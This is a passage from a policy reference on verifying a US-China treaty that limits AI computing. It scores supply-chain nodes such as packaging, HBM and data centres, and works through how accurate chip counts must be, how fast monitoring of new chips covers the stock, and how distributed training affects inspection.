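Challenge inspections of suspicious sites are a weak point. A member could request one, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval has to be unanimous, so while the council has two members, each can veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A similar rule for AI would need a larger council, because two members can't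 outvote each other.

### Taiwan without a signature

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would almost certainly object to its signing the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by its principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

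This would get inspectors into TSMC's fabs without settling Taiwan's legal status. But the draft creates problems that didn't arise in the nuclear case:

- The technical body would give the United States and China everything it collects, unfiltered. TSMC's production records would therefore go to Beijing.
- Taiwan would have no vote on the rules. The council could invite other parties to its discussions, but Taiwan wouldn't be a party.
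- Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking tools to states outside the treaty and to companies located there. Read literally, this could stop ASML from supplying TSMC. Beijing would say that TSMC's factories are inside a member state, and Taipei would say that they are not.

A separate agreement could deal with each of these by letting Taiwan's own inspectors work alongside the technical body's, releasing only chip totals to the council, and treating TSMC as a member's company when it buys tools. Taiwan's government could demand a lot in return, because the treaty couldn't account for most of the world's new AI chips without its cooperation. However, both council members would have to approve the terms, and Beijing might resist any that made Taiwan look like an independent state.

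### What each side could check for itself

Under the draft, the United States and China would also do their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence. Harack and colleagues think these unilateral checks can show the broad shape of a rival's AI programme and may reveal undeclared sites, which makes a false declaration riskier.

Satellites can't show what the chips are computing. Spies or hackers might find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt that a treaty could rely on them. Security practices change, so a source that works this year may stop working the next. Both sides would need equally good sources, which is unlikely. A government that catches a violation may have to stay silent, because revealing the evidence could expose its source.

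Unilateral checking is less promising for AI than its Cold War record suggests. According to Harack and colleagues, states verified every nuclear arms agreement before 1987 without cooperative inspections. But those agreements limited things like missile launchers, which satellites could count, and a training run has nothing comparable for satellites to count.

Harack and colleagues therefore give national intelligence a supporting role and rely on cooperation for the rest. In their main scheme, hardware in each side's data centres would produce a kind of digital seal on the code and data used. Both sides would then check samples of the sealed material in a jointly built data centre from which neither could copy anything. They suggest putting this data centre in neutral territory, which would add a third government to the smallest group that must agree. They think states could verify rules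 on data-centre computation within five years of serious effort, but not today.

Scher and colleagues are willing to start sooner and accept a greater sacrifice. Operators would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors couldn't determine. This is easier to verify, since inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off, but it would be hard to persuade a government that had just spent billions on the chips to agree. Both schemes need inspectors in China and the United States.

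### China's draft controls on AI exports

China has begun to control its own technology exports, while the United States limits what China can buy. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list that companies can't export freely. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters.

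ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. A model would be covered if it used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministries took comments until 15 November before settling the final list, but companies had to start registering exports of all 40 technologies immediately.

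As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. The other two tests would therefore cover more models at first. The 10^26 figure still matters for a future agreement because the American executive order of 2023 also used it, so negotiators would have a number that officials in both countries have already worked with. But the Chinese draft covers technology leaving the country, so it wouldn't require a company to report a training run in China.

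The new controls could also complicate inspection. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. It could decide that showing a chip design or a model's code to foreign inspectors is an export. A treaty would need to exempt such disclosures, because the ministry could otherwise delay an inspection by withholding a licence.

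The timing shows how uncertain cooperation is. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reports that only a month earlier, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start a dialogue on AI. That dialogue is one place where they could discuss inspections, but both governments are adding controls while they talk.

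### Does denying supply make inspection harder to obtain?

One view is that using a chokepoint to deny supply now will make China less willing to accept inspection later. The opposing view is that denial creates bargaining power, because China might accept inspectors in exchange for chips it can't make.

The case for bargaining power starts from China's shortage of high-end chips. TrendForce's figures for 2026 show domestic chips rising from 45% to nearly 90% of the Chinese market while their shipments grow by 83%. If both are right, the market shrinks by about 8%, so Chinese developers are getting slightly fewer high-end chips in a year when they want many more. They were still trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad in November. Scher and colleagues also use access to chips as an incentive in their draft, which would let members make, buy and use AI chips under supervision and deny them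 to everyone else.

There is also a small precedent for inspection visits in China. American officials who want to see how a Chinese firm uses controlled American goods need China's commerce ministry to arrange the visit. In October 2022, BIS announced that firms could lose access to such goods if their government kept blocking these visits. The ministry then allowed more of them, and that December BIS removed more than twenty Chinese firms from its list of buyers it had not been able to verify. The threat probably helped. But the officials were checking imported goods, and a Chinese firm that depended on those goods had a reason to press its government to cooperate. Letting officials visit SMIC to count Chinese chips would be a much bigger concession.

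The argument against denying China chips is that it encourages China to build a supply chain that no outsider can observe. In December 2025, TrendForce expected domestic chips to take about half of China's high-end market in 2026, and within a year it had raised that forecast to nearly 90%. The change comes partly from Nvidia's departure and partly from Chinese government policy, which favours domestic chips. Chinese developers may want Nvidia's chips, but inspections would require the consent of their government, which has partly decided to do without those chips.

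Denial also gives China a reason to hide what it has. Some of Huawei's chips contain smuggled memory or dies that TSMC made without knowing the real customer. An honest declaration would give American prosecutors evidence and show BIS which gaps to close next, so Beijing could reasonably see an inspection as a way to tighten export controls. An agreement would have to forbid that use of the data, and probably offer an amnesty for chips declared by a deadline.

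Bargaining power from denying exports also shrinks over time. Suppose the United States offered to sell China chips worth 500,000 H100-equivalents a year in return for inspections. In 2026, that would equal 57% of Huawei's estimated output. If Huawei's output doubled each year, the same offer would equal 14% of it by 2028. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Huawei will remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030, so the offer would still have some value, but China would probably accept fewer inspections in return.

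The evidence supports the bargaining argument for chips that China imports or rents, and the opposing argument for chips it makes itself. The difference depends largely on whether the governments denying supply are willing to stop. A restriction works as a bargaining tool only if China knows what it must do to have the restriction lifted. Most current controls include no such condition, and the MATCH Act would make some of them harder to relax. Supplier states that want inspections could offer a set number of chips for each Chinese site that admits inspectors, and start while the offer is still attractive.

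In any agreement that limits both countries, Beijing would want to check American data centres, including the five largest that Epoch AI has identified, and it may want this more than it wants chips. Only Washington can grant that access, which no export control can provide.

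## Scoring the points and testing the ranking

An assessor can compare the nodes by giving each one a score from 0 to 3 on each of the six criteria. The scores below are this reference's own judgement, and another assessor could reasonably change many of them by a point. They assume that the United States and its allies want either to restrict AI computing in China or to agree with China on verifying it. A higher score is always better for that purpose:

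- Concentration: 3 if one firm or country dominates, 0 if there are many suppliers.
- AI share: 3 if over 90% of the flow is for AI, 0 if hardly any is.
- Observation: 3 for chips and their running time, 2 for finished chips, 1 for parts or plans, 0 for nothing about AI chips.
- Required parties: 3 if one willing government is enough, 0 if China has to consent.
- Speed: 3 if a measure takes effect within months, 0 if it takes many years.
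- Hard to replace: 3 if China would need many years to do without the node, 0 if it would need weeks.

| Node | Concentration | AI share | Observation | Required parties | Speed | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | 3: only ASML makes EUV machines | 1: most wafers are not for AI | 0: toolmakers see machines, not chips | 2: three friendly governments | 1: existing machines keep running | 3: EUV took decades to develop |
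| Design software | 2: three main suppliers | 0: every kind of chip needs it | 1: support requests may reveal a new design | 3: Washington has acted alone | 1: finished designs remain usable | 2: Chinese tools lag behind |
| Materials | 3: China dominates refining | 0: most uses are unrelated to AI | 0: a shipment reveals nothing about AI | 0: China controls the supply | 1: users hold stocks | 1: some other sources exist |
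| Fabrication | 3: TSMC makes nearly all AI dies outside China | 1: about 12% of advanced wafers | 1: a foundry counts dies, not finished chips | 2: mainly Taiwan | 2: new dies reach buyers within a year | 2: SMIC is a weaker substitute |
| HBM | 2: three main makers | 3: over 90% by value | 1: makers count stacks, not chips | 2: mainly South Korea and the US | 2: shortages appear within months | 3: Chinese HBM is very scarce |
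| Advanced packaging | 3: TSMC dominates | 3: over 90% of CoWoS | 2: packagers count and test whole chips | 2: mainly Taiwan | 2: chips ship about eight weeks later | 1: China can package with lower yields |
| Sales, assembly and shipping | 1: few designers but many resellers | 2: carriers also handle other goods | 2: sellers know the model and next buyer | 1: every transit country matters | 2: reporting can start with new sales | 1: smugglers soon find new resellers |
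| Data centres | 2: few large owners but many sites | 1: most sites do other work | 3: inspectors can measure running time | 0: China has to admit inspectors | 3: visits can start within months | 1: work can move to another site |
| Cloud providers | 2: a few firms dominate | 2: bills list AI chips separately | 3: bills link customers to chip-hours | 1: Chinese providers are out of reach | 3: the records already exist | 1: customers can move or split work |

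The concentration score for data centres reflects who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so this concentration makes the United States easier to check than China.

The scores for required parties can change quickly, because they depend on politics. Fortune (2025) reported that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, responded by forming a task force with the digital minister. If all the main transit countries actually monitored chip shipments this way, sales and shipping would score a 2.

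### Why the totals mislead

Adding up each row puts HBM and packaging first with 13 points, followed by cloud providers with 12 and fabrication with 11. Lithography tools and data centres tie at 10. This tie shows a flaw in the method, because a toolmaker can't provide any evidence about a training run, however willing it is, while a data centre can provide the best evidence, but only if its government lets inspectors in.

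High scores on other criteria can't make up for a required party's refusal to consent. If China agreed to inspections, the data-centre score for required parties might rise from 0 to 2, and the total from 10 to 12. That would put data centres only one point ahead of fabrication, even though inspectors would go from seeing nothing inside Chinese data centres to measuring how their chips run.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give data centres zero until China consented, which is correct for verification. But it would also give lithography tools zero because they reveal nothing about AI chips, which is wrong for a government that only wants to restrict supply and doesn't need that information. It is better to decide which criteria are essential for the purpose, remove any node that scores zero on one of them, and rank the rest.

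A refusal to consent also limits a system of several nodes, because counts made outside China miss most of Huawei's chips. The Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Even that is enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

### Four rankings

The criteria that matter for restriction are concentration, required parties, speed and difficulty of replacement. The restriction ranking below adds the scores for these four and breaks ties by difficulty of replacement, then by speed. The other three rankings are judgements about which facts each node can supply. They assume that the necessary governments cooperate, and a dash means that the node can't do the job.

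| Node | Total of all six scores | Restricting a rival | Accounting for new chips | Finding existing chips | Checking use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Lithography tools | 10 | 2 | 7 | – | – |
| Fabrication | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Design software | 9 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Advanced packaging | 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Cloud providers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Sales, assembly and shipping | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | – |
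| Data centres | 10 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Materials | 5 | – | – | – | – |

The ranking largely reverses when the goal changes from restriction to checking use. The five best nodes for restriction can't show what a chip is computing. Data centres rank first for checking use but don't help restrict China, because only China can close its own sites.

Sales, assembly and shipping score poorly for restriction because smugglers can easily replace a reseller. They rank first for finding existing chips because old invoices still show who bought what. Because invoices don't give a chip's current location, investigators would use them to decide which owners to question and then look for the chips in data centres.

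Packaging ranks first for new chips because it is the earliest point where complete chips can be counted. HBM ranks fourth because delivered memory is not yet part of a finished chip, but HBM records are valuable for checking the packager's count.

Cloud providers come second for checking use because they see a large part of frontier training but not all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that together they used roughly 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train mostly on chips they own, so inspectors would need to visit their data centres. Even the five developers with the most capacity probably used less than half the world's total, so checking only well-known AI companies would leave out most of the chips.

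Some of these positions would change if one score changed by a single point. About half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 probably contain no HBM, which could justify lowering HBM's score for difficulty of replacement from 3 to 2. Lithography tools and fabrication would then rank above HBM for restriction. Data centres' first place for checking use is much more secure, because no other node can show how long a developer runs its own chips.

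### How accurate a chip count has to be

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips for the world stock is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. They took it from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 20 million.

Suppose a chip balance for the whole stock is wrong by 1%, so that 202,000 H100-equivalents are missing. In FP16 at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

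202,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

They could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days. A count that is 99% accurate is therefore not nearly good enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The required accuracy depends on how many chips could break the limit in the time available:

| Limit on training | H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run | Share of 20.2 million |
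|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 1.6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.0016% |

A violator with more time needs fewer chips. Over a full year, 8,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP, so the count would have to be accurate to about 0.04%.

Public estimates are far less precise than this. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. An error of 50% is roughly 300 times too large for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Such estimates help decide where to look, but only serial numbers and physical counts could be accurate enough.

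A 1% error is less alarming if the missing chips have many owners. If 100 unconnected owners each held 2,020 of them, any one owner would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors should therefore calculate a separate balance for each owner and each country as well as for the world. In a world total, an overcount in one place could also cancel out a large shortage in another.

The records must also distinguish missing chips from chips waiting to be installed. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The difference of 4 to 8 million is 20 to 40 times the 1% error. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Owners would have to report every chip in storage, because otherwise smuggled chips could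 be mistaken for chips waiting to be installed.

Random checks of a chip registry would need larger samples at this accuracy. If 0.16% of registered chips are missing, a random sample of about 1,900 has a 95% chance of including at least one. For the shares that correspond to limits of 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, the samples would need to be about 19,000 and 186,000. A missing chip could be a clerical mistake, so inspectors who found one would then count all the chips its owner had registered. Sampling can't find chips that were never registered, so the factories' own totals have to be right.

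### How quickly monitoring new chips covers the stock

Suppose monitors start tracking every new chip today but can't find any of the old ones. If the world's installed capacity multiplies by G each year and no chips retire, the share they cover after t years is:

coverage = 1 − 1 ÷ G^t

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock grew somewhat faster in 2025, when it tripled.

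| What happens to production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 3 times a year | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Capacity grows 2.5 times a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Capacity grows 1.5 times a year | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| Yearly production stays at its current level | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Production stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the current rate, new chips would make up half of the world's capacity after about nine months. The rows for slower growth matter because growth may be slowing. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between two generations of chips.

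The fourth row shows the effect of a production cap. If capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, 60% of today's stock is less than a year old. If production were capped at that amount per year, monitored chips would take about 20 months to make up half the total, more than twice as long as without the cap.

A complete halt in production removes the effect, because with no new chips G is 1 and coverage stays at zero however long the monitoring lasts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt production at any plant that inspectors can't yet track. During such a halt, finding existing chips would be the only way to bring more capacity under monitoring, so sales records and data centres would matter more than packaging.

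Growing coverage also doesn't reduce the number of unmonitored chips. After two years at the current rate, only 16% of capacity would be outside the system, but that 16% would be the same 20 million H100-equivalents as at the start. They would stop being a danger only as they wore out, and Epoch AI thinks chips probably last three to six years. Owners might keep them running longer during a halt, since they couldn't buy replacements.

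Delay is harmful for the same reason. If governments took a year to agree, inspectors would start with about 50 million unmonitored H100-equivalents instead of 20 million.

The formula also applies to monitoring features that manufacturers build into new chips, such as on-chip metering, a circuit that counts the operations a chip performs. Metering could eventually let chips report their own use, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If every new chip had a meter and capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, metered chips would make up 97% of capacity after four years. Development time is a greater obstacle than deployment time, because chip production may become less concentrated while engineers are still working on the meters. Some nodes that now score 3 for concentration could then score lower.

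### Falling limits

A fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, so governments might have to lower it. Suppose they start at 10^26 FLOP and divide the limit by three each year, in line with the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. Fewer chips could then break the limit each year, while the stock that could hide them kept growing:

| Time from the start | Limit | H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run | Share of the stock if it grows 2.5 times a year | Share of the stock if production stops |
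|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,800 | 0.021% | 0.054% |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 0.003% | 0.018% |

In a growing market, the count would have to become about 7.5 times more accurate every year. If production halted, new chips would no longer increase coverage, but the required accuracy would rise more slowly. It would rise more slowly still if the agreement also restricted research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, the required accuracy after two years of a halt would be about 0.07%.

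Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit below which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They conclude that, of the three verification jobs, finding hidden capacity reaches this point first. Tracking new chips has no clear breaking point, because inspectors follow each chip individually whatever the limit is. Checking the use of known chips doesn't have one either, because inspectors can have a site switched off if they can't determine what it is doing. A lower limit still makes both jobs more expensive, because it covers more owners and sites.

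Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, which concentrate on controlling known chips and give less attention to tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. They think progress on detection may be harder, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean researchers should put most of their effort there.

Falling limits therefore affect the ranking for existing chips most. At 10^27 FLOP, a violator working in one place needs a site so large that data centres could reasonably rank first. At 10^24 FLOP, it needs only about 40 ordinary servers, which satellites won't find. Sales records then matter much more, as do interviews and reports from staff. Packaging ranks first for new chips at any of these limits, but its records must be almost perfect at the lowest one.

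### Training spread over many sites

Developers can train a model across several data centres, as OpenAI and Google have already done with leading models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. Either can make training harder to detect, and decentralised training could also leave a government without anyone it can order to stop.

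Kryś and colleagues think computing power still matters despite this. Spreading out the chips changes how developers use them but doesn't reduce the number they need. They expect the largest technology companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. They are more worried about customers who divide a job among cloud providers, which would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information.

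Rahman (2026) simulated distributed training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit he considered while keeping each site too small to fall under the proposed registration rules. Using many sites would be less efficient than using one and therefore cost more, but the extra cost would be too small for governments to rely on it to prevent the practice.

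Rahman based the simulation on experiments with much smaller models and far fewer sites, and the largest published run of this kind used about a hundredth of the computation he thinks is feasible. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. Some of his assumptions favour the violator, including a plentiful supply of good training data.

He concludes that technical countermeasures aren't enough by themselves. A chip registry would work best alongside whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and he thinks the combination could make such training possible to monitor again. He also recommends that registration rules consider how much memory a group of chips has as well as how fast it is.

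Both papers support ranking chip records above searches for buildings. If spreading the work across many small sites halved its efficiency, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 65,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,500. The missing chips would then be slightly easier to notice, because a chip count would have to be accurate only to 0.32%. But a satellite search would have to find many small sites instead of one large one.

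Distributed training would lower two scores. Data centres would drop from 1 to 0 for difficulty of replacement, because a developer could do without any particular site. Cloud providers would drop from 3 to 2 for observation unless they combined their records. The scores for packaging and HBM would stay the same, because the developer would still need the chips.

### Which nodes check each other best

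Two nodes provide a good check on each other when they record the same chips but have different owners, governments and reasons to lie. Suppose each node's record fails to reveal a diversion 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both records fail only 4% of the time. If one firm copies the other's figures, both still fail 20% of the time.

| Pair | What inspectors compare | Why the records are fairly independent | What the pair can miss |
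|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM | Memory delivered with memory in finished chips | Different firms, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea | Chips without HBM and most Chinese-made chips |
| Packaging and data centres | Serial numbers shipped with serial numbers found | The manufacturer and the owner are different parties | Chips made before monitoring began |
| Sales and data centres | Chips bought with chips present | The seller keeps one record and inspectors make the other | Chips bought through a front company |
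| Data centres and cloud providers | Measured running time with billed time | Customers dispute bills for hours they didn't use | Work at companies that train on their own chips |
| Lithography tools and fabrication | Machines serviced with machines declared | The toolmaker and the fab keep separate records | Second-hand and Chinese-made machines |

Packaging and HBM are the best pair for establishing how many chips exist. Packaging and data centres are better for showing that none disappeared later, because they cover the whole route from the factory to the place of use. If inspectors found a shortage, they could use sales records to work out which company last had the missing chips.

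Journalists have already compared chip sales with the chips in data centres in one case. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that the cloud company Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Inspectors with access to the sites and the serial numbers could confirm or disprove this quickly.

Customs records can provide another check, since the exporting and importing countries should report the same trade. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would represent 64,000 to 91,000 chips. Countries often record the same trade differently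 for innocent reasons, so the mismatch justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

Fabrication and packaging records are a weak pair at TSMC because the company keeps both. Cloud bills and training logs are a weak pair for the same reason when the cloud provider is also the developer. In both cases, inspectors need an outside record, such as HBM deliveries or electricity use.
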